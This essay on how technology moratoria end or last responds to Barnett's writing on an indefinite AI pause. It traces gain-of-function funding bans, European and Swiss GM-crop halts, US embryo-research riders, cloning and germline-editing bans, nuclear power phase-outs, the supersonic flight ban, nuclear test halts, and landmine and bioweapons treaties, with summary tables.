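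The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent resist treatment or bringing back an extinct one. It covers any biological agent, whereas the 2014 pause covered only three kinds of virus. The ban has no end date, but officials must review the policy at least every four years.

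The 2025 suspension continues for research that only might produce such an outcome, until agencies have issued guidance and set up an independent review body. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will then end and researchers can submit the paused projects for review. The policy allows 90 days to create the review body, until 18 October 2026, and 120 days to issue the guidance, until 17 November, although another passage allows 180 days. The policy itself was delayed, so these deadlines may also be missed.

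Forty projects that agencies suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of dangerous experiments, told the article's reporters that the new policy could be too loose or too strict.

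Barnett could not have known this in 2023, but one of his three examples no longer counts as a halt that ended for good. It does not clearly count as a lasting halt either. The ban covers only federal money, and according to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. The ban also rests on a presidential order, so a later president could withdraw it without asking Congress.

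### Europe's halt on new crops

After approving some modified carnations in October 1998, European governments approved no other genetically modified (GM) plant for more than five years, although they never passed a moratorium. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the European Union had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Approving a product required 62 of the ministers' 87 weighted votes, and the five countries held 30, enough to block approval. The European Commission, the Union's executive, could decide when ministers deadlocked, but for years it avoided doing so.

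In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina, which grew most of the world's GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization that Europe was shutting out their farmers. In September the European Union adopted the labelling and tracing rules that the five countries had demanded, and these took full effect in April 2004. Ministers deadlocked again that month over a sweetcorn called Bt11, but this time the Commission approved it for import, on 19 May 2004. In 2006, after the halt had ended, the trade panel ruled that it had caused unjustified delays. The complaint and the new rules came so close together that it is hard to say whether the Commission would have acted with only one of them.

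The halt ended for importers, who have since obtained dozens of approvals, mostly for animal feed, but it hardly ended for farmers. European farmers still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize that dates from before the halt. The only other GM crop the Union approved for cultivation was a potato for making starch, in 2010, and its maker stopped selling it in Europe two years later. A 2015 law lets each country forbid cultivation of a crop even when the Union has approved it, and seventeen countries chose to do so throughout their territory. The formal obstacle to approvals disappeared after five and a half years, but something close to a de facto ban on growing new GM crops has lasted since 1998.

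The EU may now be starting to loosen its restrictions for some newer crops. New genomic techniques, such as gene editing, change a plant's DNA at chosen points, often without adding genes from another species. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that the laws on genetically modified (GM) crops apply to gene-edited ones. Plant scientists, seed companies and large farming organisations objected, and in 2023 the European Commission proposed lighter rules. In December 2025 negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed on a text. It exempts plants from most of the GM laws if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes, except those engineered to resist herbicides. The new rules would apply two years after the law enters into force, so farmers could not grow crops under them until 2028 at the earliest. Older GM crops would stay under the existing rules.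 Politicians who could not agree to lift a restriction may still agree to exempt some new products from it.

### Five renewals in Switzerland

On 27 November 2005, about 56% of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops. Parliament has repeatedly extended it. The ETH Board's *Gene Technology Act*, a notice from the body that oversees Switzerland's federal universities of technology, describes the extension to the end of 2025 as the fourth. In June 2025 Parliament voted to extend it again, to the end of 2030, according to SECB's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page from the government's expert committee on biosafety. If the moratorium runs until then, it will have lasted 25 years.

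The official reason for Switzerland's moratorium on GM crops has changed over time. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009), the government wanted three more years to develop the science. A national research programme finished that work in 2012 and found no harm to health or the environment specific to GM plants. Parliament still renewed the moratorium as part of a farm policy reform. The next reason was that officials had to work out how GM and conventional farms could exist side by side. In 2016 the government proposed confining GM crops to designated zones, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*, but Parliament chose to extend the moratorium again.

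In 2025 Switzerland's special law on new breeding techniques, such as gene editing, was still not ready, although parliament had asked for a proposal by the middle of 2024. Swissinfo reported that the government feared a legal vacuum if the moratorium lapsed first. A parliamentary committee had wanted to extend the moratorium only to 2027, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*, but the government persuaded it to accept 2030.

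Switzerland's moratorium on GM crops seems to have outlived its purpose in 2012, if that purpose was to find out whether the crops are safe, but its sunset clause worked as intended. Five times the moratorium would have expired if Parliament had done nothing, and each time a majority voted to extend it. In 2025 the lower house voted 153 to 42 for the extension, and Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the Moratorium on Genetic Engineering* (2025) reports that nobody in the upper house voted against it. Most of the public seems to agree. Ohne Gentechnik's *Switzerland extends moratorium also for new genetic engineering* cites a survey in which 79% supported an earlier extension. The publisher campaigns against GM food, but the survey came from a platform financed by the seed companies Syngenta and Bayer, which would have preferred the opposite result. A sunset clause can end rules that would otherwise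 survive because nobody repealed them, but it doesn't protect people from rules that most voters like.

There is some evidence that support for the moratorium is weakening. The lower house approved the extension to 2025 by 144 votes to 27 and rejected an exemption for gene editing, according to AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*. The share of votes against the moratorium rose from 16% in that vote to 22% at the next renewal. AgbioInvestor's *Swiss GMO Moratorium to be Extended* (2024) reports that opponents of gene editing launched a popular initiative for strict rules in September 2024.

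The moratorium may also last partly because it burdens the Swiss relatively little. Scientists can continue their research, including field trials, and companies can apply to sell imported GM food and feed. Shoppers hardly notice that Swiss farmers don't grow GM crops.

### Spending laws that Congress renews each year

The US Congress has renewed two riders on embryo research in every budget since it introduced them. A rider is a condition attached to the law that funds an agency for the year. It lapses with the budget unless Congress writes it into the next one, which formally makes it an even stricter sunset clause than the Swiss one.

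An earlier halt on the same research arose almost by accident. Rules from 1975 allowed federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation only after an ethics board had reviewed the project. The board's charter expired in 1980 and no administration appointed a new one, so for almost thirteen years nobody had the authority to approve funding applications. Congress abolished the review requirement in 1993, at the urging of patients and scientists.

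That success was brief. Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, and in January 1996 two of them, Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker, attached a rider to the health budget. It forbids federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, and Congress has renewed it about thirty times. Removing it would mean reopening the argument over abortion while trying to pass a budget for the whole health department, so each year it is easiest to copy the old wording.

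Human embryonic stem cell research went ahead despite the rider. In 1998 James Thomson at the University of Wisconsin obtained the first human embryonic stem cells, using private money. Government lawyers then concluded that the rider did not cover research on the cells, because a stem cell is not an embryo, and a federal appeals court accepted this reading in 2011. Federal agencies can therefore fund experiments on the cells but not their derivation from embryos. Scientists also had less reason to fight the rider because this compromise made it less restrictive.

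Another rider, from December 2015, blocks trials that would start with an embryo carrying heritable genetic changes. American researchers need the FDA's permission to test a new treatment on patients, and the rider forbids the FDA to acknowledge an application for such a trial, so the application counts as never received. Unlike the funding rider, this one also stops privately funded trials. Congress has renewed it about ten times. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the full committee put it back within weeks.

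It also blocks a technique that Britain legalised in 2015. Some women carry faults in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and these faults can give their children fatal diseases. Doctors can move the nuclear DNA from the parents' fertilised egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. British doctors reported in July 2025 that eight children had been born this way. American patients who want the procedure have to go abroad.

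### Cloning and edited children

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning human beings and asked private researchers to hold back too. That June his bioethics commission recommended a law against human cloning that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Congress never passed such a law because members could not agree on whether to allow cloned embryos for research. Dozens of other countries adopted bans with no end date. The first binding international ban, a protocol to a Council of Europe treaty, took effect in March 2001.

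Some countries have relaxed their laws against human cloning without allowing cloned babies. Australia banned all human cloning in 2002 and required a review of the law within three years. After the review, Parliament in 2006 allowed scientists to clone embryos for research but kept the ban on using them to start a pregnancy. This gives some support to scheduled reviews, since legislators changed the part of the law that researchers had made a case for changing.

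Few people have pressed for reproductive cloning, and it still seems very dangerous. In a 2018 study, Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned with the method used to clone Dolly the sheep. They transferred embryos made from fetal cells into 21 surrogate mothers and obtained two healthy babies. That the bans have lasted is therefore weak evidence that governments can resist a tempting technology, or that they would refuse to reconsider if cloning became safe.

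Many bans on heritable genome editing are older than the tools that made it practical. Germany outlawed the deliberate alteration of human reproductive cells from 1991, and a European treaty that forbids heritable changes took effect in December 1999. CRISPR, the method that made precise editing cheap, arrived only in 2012. Germany's ban, at least, did not begin as a moratorium. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies and found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with some exceptions, and none that explicitly allowed it.

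Despite the bans, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui made the first attempt, announcing in November 2018 the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China made the practice a crime in 2021. In 2019 a group of scientists that included Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 call, proposed a worldwide moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Under the proposal, each country could then decide for itself after giving public notice and holding a debate. In May 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

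Companies that treat patients with genetic changes that are not inherited are among the supporters of the call for a ten-year moratorium. They have good reason to fear that a scandal over edited babies would damage their business. Other companies see an opportunity in embryo editing. The American start-up Preventive announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether the procedure can be made safe, and Manhattan Genomics, also American, has a similar aim. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Until recently hardly anyone with money wanted the bans on heritable editing to end, so the next decade will be a better test of whether they can last than their first 25 years were.

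### Testing the two classes

The table adds two short halts to the cases that Barnett named or left out. Durations for the standing bans run from when the first binding international rule took effect.

| Halt | Start | Legal form | Planned end | Renewals | What ended it or keeps it | Length by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 | Voluntary | Once risks were assessed | 0 | Agreed precautions | 7 months |
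| Bird flu transmission studies | January 2012 | Voluntary | 60 days | Extended informally | Researchers' decision | 1 year |
| Gain-of-function funding | October 2014 | Government funding rule | New policy | 0 | New review framework | 3 years 2 months |
| Gain-of-function funding, again | May 2025 | Presidential order, then policy | None for the ban; guidance and a review body for the suspension | 0 | Still in force | 1 year 5 months |
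| 23andMe's health reports | November 2013 | FDA warning to one company | Proof of accuracy | 0 | FDA approvals | 3 years 5 months |
| New GM products in the EU | October 1998 | Blocked approvals | Labelling and tracing rules | 0 | New rules and a trade dispute | 5 years 7 months |
| US funding for research on in vitro fertilisation | 1980 | Review by a board that no longer existed | None | 0 | Act of Congress | Almost 13 years |
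| Growing GM crops in Switzerland | November 2005 | Constitution, then statute | 5 years | 5 | Votes in Parliament | Almost 21 years |
| US funding for embryo destruction | January 1996 | Budget rider | 1 year | About 30 | Votes in Congress | Over 30 years |
| US trials of heritable changes | December 2015 | Budget rider | 1 year | About 10 | Votes in Congress | Almost 11 years |
| Human reproductive cloning | March 2001 | Treaty and national laws | None | Not needed | Danger, moral objections, little demand | Over 25 years |
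| Heritable genome editing | December 1999 | Treaty and national laws | None | Not needed | Danger, moral objections | Almost 27 years |

Barnett's third example of a quickly lifted halt is 23andMe. In 2013 the FDA told the company to stop selling health reports based on customers' DNA until it had shown that they were accurate. The company supplied evidence, and the FDA allowed some reports in 2015 and the first ones on the risk of disease in April 2017. This is the only halt in the table that ended because a developer met a standard of proof. The others ended when people agreed on new rules, dropped an old one or decided to resume.

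Barnett's two classes describe the shortest and longest halts reasonably well, but they leave out the three that lawmakers have repeatedly renewed. Some halts also returned after being lifted, which the classes suggest would not happen. Embryo research lost its federal funding again less than three years after regaining it, and the virus research lost its funding again after seven years.

The table also allows a rough estimate of whether halts become harder to lift as they age. During their first six years, the twelve halts were in force for a combined 51 years or so, and five ended, a rate of about 10% a year. Those that lasted longer have been in force for a little over 90 further years combined, and only one has ended, a rate of about 1% a year. At the earlier rate, about nine endings would have been expected.

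The falling rate at which halts end could mean that they become harder to lift with age, but a mixture of weak and strong halts would produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all halts have a constant 20% chance of ending each year and the other half have a constant 1% chance. The weak ones soon end, so the average rate among the remaining halts falls even though none has become harder to lift. We cannot tell the two explanations apart from twelve hand-picked cases, particularly as several concern human embryos and have the same opponents. The early rate also drops to about 8% if the EU's halt is counted as still in force because farmers gained so little from its end.

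The histories of the individual halts support the mixture. Opposition to the Swiss moratorium grew between its last two renewals. Australia narrowed its cloning law after four years, and Britain made an exception for mitochondrial disease. The American funding rider has lasted thirty years, but officials now interpret it more narrowly than its supporters wanted. Only the gain-of-function restrictions clearly became stricter, after a pandemic that many people blamed on a laboratory.

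Most of the halts that ended early were about safety, and scientists or a specialised agency could lift them. The most durable ones depend on legislators, treaties or voters, and their supporters usually have objections that laboratory results can't answer, such as the belief that destroying an embryo is wrong. This fits Bostrom's guess that technical pauses are easier to lift than popular ones. Control over a halt can also move from scientists to politicians, as it did with the gain-of-function ban. In 2014 officials left the question largely to a scientific advisory board, but by 2025 it was up to the president.

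Only one of the older halts has ended, which is far too little evidence to establish that they end at 1% a year, so the rate is a poor guide to when the lasting bans will end. The bans on heritable editing may fail by becoming impossible to enforce, as Barnett allowed. If a country that wanted to attract the new companies let one clinic open, parents could travel there even if the 75 other countries kept their bans.

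## How restrictions on nuclear power, supersonic flight and weapons ended or lasted

The lasting halts in biology had few rich opponents. Electricity companies, aircraft makers and armies had more to lose from limits on their technologies, so those limits are a harder test of whether a restriction can last when there is demand for what it forbids. Governments have reversed many of these limits, often after twenty to forty years, but for nuclear power, changing the law has been much quicker than building new reactors.

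### Nuclear phase-outs

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* uses Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 as its example of a temporary pause that later became entrenched. The moratorium had a weak legal basis. In 2013 a court in Hesse ruled that the state government had acted unlawfully when it ordered the Biblis plant to stop, but by then the phase-out law of August 2011 had closed Biblis permanently. In 2021 the federal government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion to four energy companies, the opponents with the most money at stake, and they dropped their lawsuits.

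Germany's best chance to reverse its nuclear phase-out came in 2022, when Russia cut gas supplies to Europe. The last three reactors were due to close at the end of that year, and the government let them run for only three and a half months more. In January 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the phase-out a serious strategic mistake. By then, the owners had long since begun dismantling reactors, and demolition crews had brought down the cooling towers at Gundremmingen in October 2025. Parliament could repeal the phase-out law, but doing so would not restore those plants.

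Belgium responded differently to the same shock. A 2003 law had banned new reactors and required existing ones to close after forty years. In March 2022 the government, which included Green parties as Germany's did, decided to keep the two newest reactors running until 2035. In May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. Belgium still had less nuclear capacity at the end of 2025 than on the day of the repeal, because two older reactors had closed in the meantime. Their owner had long planned to close them and did not want to keep running them.

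Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident, and all three options on the ballot would eventually have ended its use. Parliament then set a 2010 deadline for the phase-out. Six reactors were running at the time, and six more entered service by 1985. Parliament dropped the deadline in 1997. The state forced only two reactors to close, in 1999 and 2005, and in June 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to allow new reactors to replace old ones.

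Nobody built new reactors in Sweden after the law changed. Electricity was cheap, a special tax made reactors less profitable, and by the end of 2020 their owners had closed four more. Parliament has since abolished the tax and the limit on the number of reactors. In June 2026, after a four-year selection, the project company Videberg Kraft chose Rolls-Royce to supply three reactors of 470 megawatts each, according to Vattenfall's *Videberg Kraft selects Rolls-Royce SMR as supplier for new nuclear power*. World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026) reports that the state will take 60% of the company. The first reactors could be ready in the mid-2030s, according to Demokraatti's *Ruotsi päätti tukea uutta ydinenergiahanketta* (2026), a Finnish news report. That would be about 25 years after the law changed and 50 years after Sweden's last new reactor.

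Italian voters turned against nuclear power in November 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the last plants stopped in 1990. Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law in 2009 to bring it back. In June 2011, three months after Fukushima, about 94% of referendum voters rejected the plan. The Senate approved another return in September 2026, by 81 votes to 51, according to nuclear-news' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026). The government now has a year to write rules on licensing, safety and waste. According to Cakirtekin's *Italian lawmakers approve framework law on nuclear energy* (2026), the energy minister expects the first reactors in 2034 or 2035 and points to growing demand from data centres and industry.

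In September 1990 Swiss voters put a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants into the constitution. It lapsed on schedule in 2000, and 58% of voters refused in 2003 to bring it back for another ten years. The Swiss moratorium on GM crops also has an end date, but the majority has wanted to continue it. The end of the nuclear moratorium did not settle whether new plants would be allowed. Companies applied to build three in 2008, the government suspended the applications after Fukushima, and voters approved a ban with no end date in 2017. Parliament voted in June 2026 to lift that ban, according to Dönmez (2026), in *Swiss parliament backs lifting ban on new nuclear power plants*, but voters still have to decide.

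Taiwan continued to phase out nuclear power after repealing the legal deadline for doing so. A 2017 law required all reactors to stop by 2025. Voters removed that deadline in a 2018 referendum, but the government kept its "nuclear-free homeland" policy and let the operating licences expire. The last reactor stopped in May 2025. On 28 November 2026, a majority voted to abandon the policy too, according to nuclear-news' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026). The last plant could restart in two years.

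Austria's ban has outlasted all of these. In November 1978, 50.5% of voters voted against starting up a finished plant at Zwentendorf. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month and added the ban to the constitution in 1999. At the other extreme, Ukraine's parliament halted reactor construction for five years in August 1990 but lifted the halt after three, because the newly independent country was short of energy. A nearly finished reactor at Zaporizhzhia was supplying power by the end of 1995.

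### The American halt without a ban

The United States never banned new reactors nationally, yet builders began almost none for decades. According to AI Impacts, 35 years passed between the start of construction on Shearon Harris in North Carolina in 1978 and on Vogtle 3 in Georgia in 2013. The gap between completions was shorter, at 20 years. Watts Bar 1 in Tennessee entered service in 1996 and Watts Bar 2 in 2016. Builders had begun Watts Bar 2 in 1973, abandoned it in 1985 and returned to it in 2007. Vogtle 3 entered service in 2023.

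American reactors produced about 40% more electricity in 2019 than in 1990, although Barnett is right that capacity has been flat since 1990. Most of the increase came from operators learning to keep reactors running for more of the year, so part of the industry kept improving even though it had almost stopped building.

People who blame regulation for the halt in nuclear construction often cite the physicist Bernard Cohen. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), he estimated that the real cost of labour and materials for a plant roughly doubled during the 1970s. Construction times also rose from seven years to twelve, which he thought doubled the final cost again. He concluded that regulators had quadrupled the cost of nuclear power.

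The second doubling depends heavily on interest rates, which regulators did not control. Suppose a company borrows the whole cost of a plant and spends it evenly during construction. At 5% interest, lengthening construction from seven years to twelve raises the final bill by about 14%. If the interest rate also rises to 10%, the total increase is about 60%. Interest rates were very high in the late 1970s and early 1980s, so delays that regulators caused became far more expensive than they would have been a decade earlier.

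The cost of coal plants rose as well. Charles Komanoff found in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that the real cost of a unit of nuclear capacity increased by 142% between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68% for coal. If the increase for coal reflects the general rise in construction costs, factors specific to nuclear power made its plants about 44% more expensive. That figure probably understates the effect of regulation, since coal plants also had to meet new pollution rules, but it is far below Cohen's.

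Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) examined costs item by item in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The containment building, which keeps radioactive material inside after an accident, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of this. On recent projects, workers were up to thirteen times less productive than the industry expected. The effects of regulation and poor management are difficult to separate in such figures, because some of the extra supervisors were there to document compliance.

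Foreign experience also suggests that safety rules were not the only cause of rising construction costs. In *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared seven countries. They found steep cost increases in the United States but falling costs in South Korea, where companies repeatedly built similar reactors. Critics replied that the study left out interest, which makes up much of the cost of a long delay.

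American electricity companies also needed fewer reactors. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year until the oil shock of 1973, and afterwards it grew less than half as fast. The companies eventually cancelled more than a hundred reactors, including every one ordered after 1973. Many of these cancellations came before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Regulation probably made American reactors much more expensive, but orders would have collapsed anyway. Barnett says regulators caused the flat capacity only "in part", which fits the evidence better than calling the whole halt a de facto ban.

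### State moratoria and a condition nobody met

California's law of 1976 forbids new nuclear reactors until the federal government has approved a way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste permanently. Several other American states adopted similar conditions. These laws specified what would end the bans, but the states could not meet the conditions themselves. Fifty years later, the country still has no permanent repository for waste from power plants.

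Some states eventually stopped waiting and lifted their restrictions on new nuclear plants. Wisconsin repealed its moratorium in 2016, Kentucky in 2017 and West Virginia in 2022. Illinois allowed small reactors in 2023, and in January 2026 its governor signed a law allowing large ones. In 2021, Montana dropped its requirement for a popular vote on any new plant. By late 2026, no one had completed a new power reactor in any of these states. California's moratorium is still in force, although in 2022 the state decided to keep its last nuclear plant open until 2030 instead of closing it by 2025.

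For most of this time the moratoria made little difference, because hardly anyone wanted to build a reactor in those states. This helps explain why they lasted for decades and why legislators could later repeal them with little opposition. They show that an exit condition can go unmet for half a century, but that lawmakers can still repeal the rule.

### How quickly reactors come back

Of these places, only Ukraine has so far completed a new reactor after lifting a ban or phase-out, and it already had reactors half-built.

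| Project | Construction began | Entered service | Early estimate | Approximate final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watts Bar 2, United States | 1973, resumed 2007 | 2016 | $2.5 billion to finish | $4.7 billion to finish |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | 2013 | 2023 and 2024 | $14 billion | $35 billion |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 2005 | 2023 | €3 billion | €11 billion |
| Flamanville 3, France | 2007 | First power in 2024 | €3.3 billion | €13 billion |
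| Barakah 1–4, United Arab Emirates | 2012 | 2021–2024 | $20 billion | $24–32 billion |

Neither France nor Finland had banned reactors, but French companies had not started one at home since 1991, and Finland had not built one since the 1970s. The South Korean companies that built Barakah had kept building reactors at home. Each Barakah reactor took about nine years, not much less than those at Vogtle, but cost roughly a third as much per kilowatt of capacity. This fits the argument that a long halt destroys skills, whether or not a law caused the halt.

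The likely cost of Sweden's return to nuclear power is unclear. Demokraatti mentions estimates of around €40 billion, which would be about €28,000 per kilowatt if it covered only three small reactors. Vogtle, an extremely expensive plant, cost about $15,700 per kilowatt, so the Swedish figure may cover a larger programme.

Restarting an intact reactor is much faster than building a new one. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima, restarted the first under new safety rules in August 2015 and had restarted fifteen by January 2026. The length of a legal halt may therefore matter less than what the government does with its old plants in the meantime. Germany and Taiwan gave up nuclear power about two years apart, but only Taiwan still has a plant that could soon run again.

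### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft that flies faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested whether people could get used to the booms by having aircraft make eight a day over Oklahoma City for six months. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* reports that the share of residents who said they could live with the noise fell from 91% to 73%. The FAA logged more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and over 5,000 claims for damage.

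The physicist William Shurcliff founded a campaign against sonic booms in 1967. Environmental groups joined it, as did economists who doubted that supersonic airliners would be profitable. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971. When the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States two years later, American manufacturers no longer had a supersonic airliner project to protect. The British-French Concorde carried passengers from 1976 but mostly had to keep to ocean routes.

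The FAA's stated reason for the ban could one day cease to apply. Researchers in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level of boom, according to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), and the agency said at the time that aircraft might later fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. But the rule limited speed rather than noise, and it set no test that would end the ban. Even a silent supersonic airliner would have been illegal, except on test flights with special permission. In 1990 the FAA proposed applying the ordinary limits on take-off and landing noise to supersonic aircraft, but it withdrew the proposal four years later because it wanted more research.

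On 6 June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days, by 3 December (*Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, Federal Register, 2025). The FAA published a proposal on 2 July 2026, seven months after that deadline, and accepted comments until 17 August (*FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, National Law Review). The proposal would allow aircraft to exceed the speed of sound if the pressure of the boom at the surface stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom measured about 2 pounds per square foot, or 18 times as much, based on a figure in Popular Science.

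The ban was therefore still in force in the summer of 2026, after 53 years. The Adam Smith Institute's *Supersonic again* treats it as lifted, but the order only told the FAA to begin lifting it. The FAA hopes to finish the rule that would do so, and another on noise, by mid-2027 (FAA, *Supersonic Flight*). A bill that would require the agency to act passed the House of Representatives in March 2026 and a Senate committee in July (Office of Rep. Troy E. Nehls, *Rep. Troy E. Nehls Applauds U.S. Senate Committee*, 2026). If Congress passes the bill, a later president could not restore the ban by order alone.

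New technology made it easier to defend repealing the ban on supersonic flight. At low supersonic speeds and suitable altitudes, the atmosphere can bend the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground. The American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this with a small aircraft in January 2025. Popular Science objects that the FAA wants to lift the ban before anyone has tested how communities respond to the new aircraft.

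Passengers may have to wait much longer for supersonic flights than for the change in the law. Boom plans to put its airliner into service in 2029, but the Adam Smith Institute expects the early 2030s, mainly because no established manufacturer would build the engine and Boom has to develop its own. Only fourteen Concordes carried passengers, according to the institute. The American ban never applied over the Atlantic, so high costs must have limited supersonic travel too.

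### Nuclear tests

The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests ended within three years, although Barnett cites it as a temporary halt that governments later made permanent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped all tests, including underground ones, in early November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. They failed to agree on one, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. The United States followed two weeks later. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

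The 1963 treaty came after the moratorium had collapsed and the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two sides close to war. It was narrower than the moratorium, banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they spread radioactive fallout or were easy to detect. Governments could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left those legal. About three-quarters of all nuclear tests have taken place underground. France and China did not sign, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

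Barnett could have used a better example, the American halt to nuclear testing. In 1992 Congress stopped tests for nine months. The law then allowed up to fifteen more until September 1996, after which it banned them unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the halt and used none of the fifteen. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which ended the ban under the law, but the United States did not resume testing. The halt has now lasted 34 years, and for most of that time no law has required it.

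Self-interest probably explains much of the halt in nuclear testing. The United States had already carried out more than a thousand tests and could check its weapons with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Countries with less experience would have learned more from further tests. The halt is therefore weak evidence that a government will continue to go without a technology it badly wants.

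The American halt to nuclear testing has no firm legal basis. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has never entered into force. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said days later that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions, and no American explosion seems to have followed. But a president could end the halt without asking Congress to repeal a law, just as President Clinton could extend it.

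### Landmines and biological weapons

The Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, took effect in March 1999 and has no end date. Members can leave on six months' notice. No member gave notice for 26 years, until Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did in June 2025. Finland and Poland followed that summer. All five border Russia, which never joined and had used mines heavily since invading Ukraine in 2022. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

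Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member at war remains bound until the fighting ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending its obligations, which the convention does not provide for. The drafters had tried to prevent members from leaving when mines would be most useful, but the rule only changed the legal form of Ukraine's departure.

More than 150 countries remain in the convention, so the ban covers fewer countries than before but has not collapsed. The countries that left can also recover the technology far more quickly than a country can recover nuclear power, since mines are cheap and their designs are well known. Finland and Lithuania were already planning to manufacture them before their withdrawals took effect.

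A ban can appear to last when it does not, as happened with biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against them in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it was inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments understood the size of the programme only after the head of one of its institutes defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

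The treaty did not provide for routine inspections. It has been in force without interruption since 1975, but one of its leading members ignored it for about seventeen years. Counting the years a ban has been in force can therefore greatly overstate how long countries have gone without the technology.

### What ended the restrictions

The table measures each restriction from the decision or law that began it, and each treaty from the date it took effect.

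| Halt | Start | Legal form | Planned end | Renewals | What ended it or keeps it | Length by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reactors in California | 1976 | State law | Federal approval of waste disposal | Not needed | Condition unmet | 50 years |
| Nuclear power in Austria | 1978 | Referendum, law, constitution | None | Not needed | Public opposition | 48 years |
| Nuclear power in Sweden | 1980 | Decision of parliament | None; old reactors to close by 2010 | Not needed | Vote in parliament | 30 years |
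| New reactors in Wisconsin | 1984 | State law | Federal waste disposal | Not needed | Repeal | 32 years |
| Nuclear power in Italy | 1987 | Referendum | None | Confirmed by voters in 2011 | Energy security, rising demand | 39 years |
| New reactors in Illinois | 1987 | State law | Federal waste disposal | Not needed | Repeal, rising demand | 38 years |
| New reactors in Ukraine | 1990 | Decision of parliament | 5 years | 0 | Energy shortage | 3 years |
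| New reactors in Switzerland | 1990 | Constitution | 10 years | 0 | Expiry | 10 years |
| Nuclear power in Belgium | 2003 | Law | None | Not needed | War and energy prices | 22 years |
| Nuclear power in Germany | 2011 | Government order, then law | 3 months | Replaced by a ban | Law and dismantling | Over 15 years |
| Nuclear power in Taiwan | 2017 | Law, then policy | None | Not needed | Popular vote | Almost 10 years |
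| New reactors in Switzerland, again | 2018 | Law | None | Not needed | Popular vote pending | Almost 9 years |
| Supersonic flight over the US | 1973 | FAA rule | None | Not needed | Repeal unfinished | 53 years |
| All nuclear tests by three powers | 1958 | Voluntary | A treaty | Extended informally | Soviet tests | 2 years 10 months |
| Nuclear tests above ground | 1963 | Treaty | None | Not needed | Fallout, underground alternative | 63 years |
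| American nuclear explosions | 1992 | Law, then policy | 9 months, then limited tests | Several | Little need to test | 34 years |
| Biological weapons | 1975 | Treaty | None | Not needed | Still in force, after a secret breach | 51 years |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1999 | Treaty | None | Not needed | Still in force; five countries left | 27 years |
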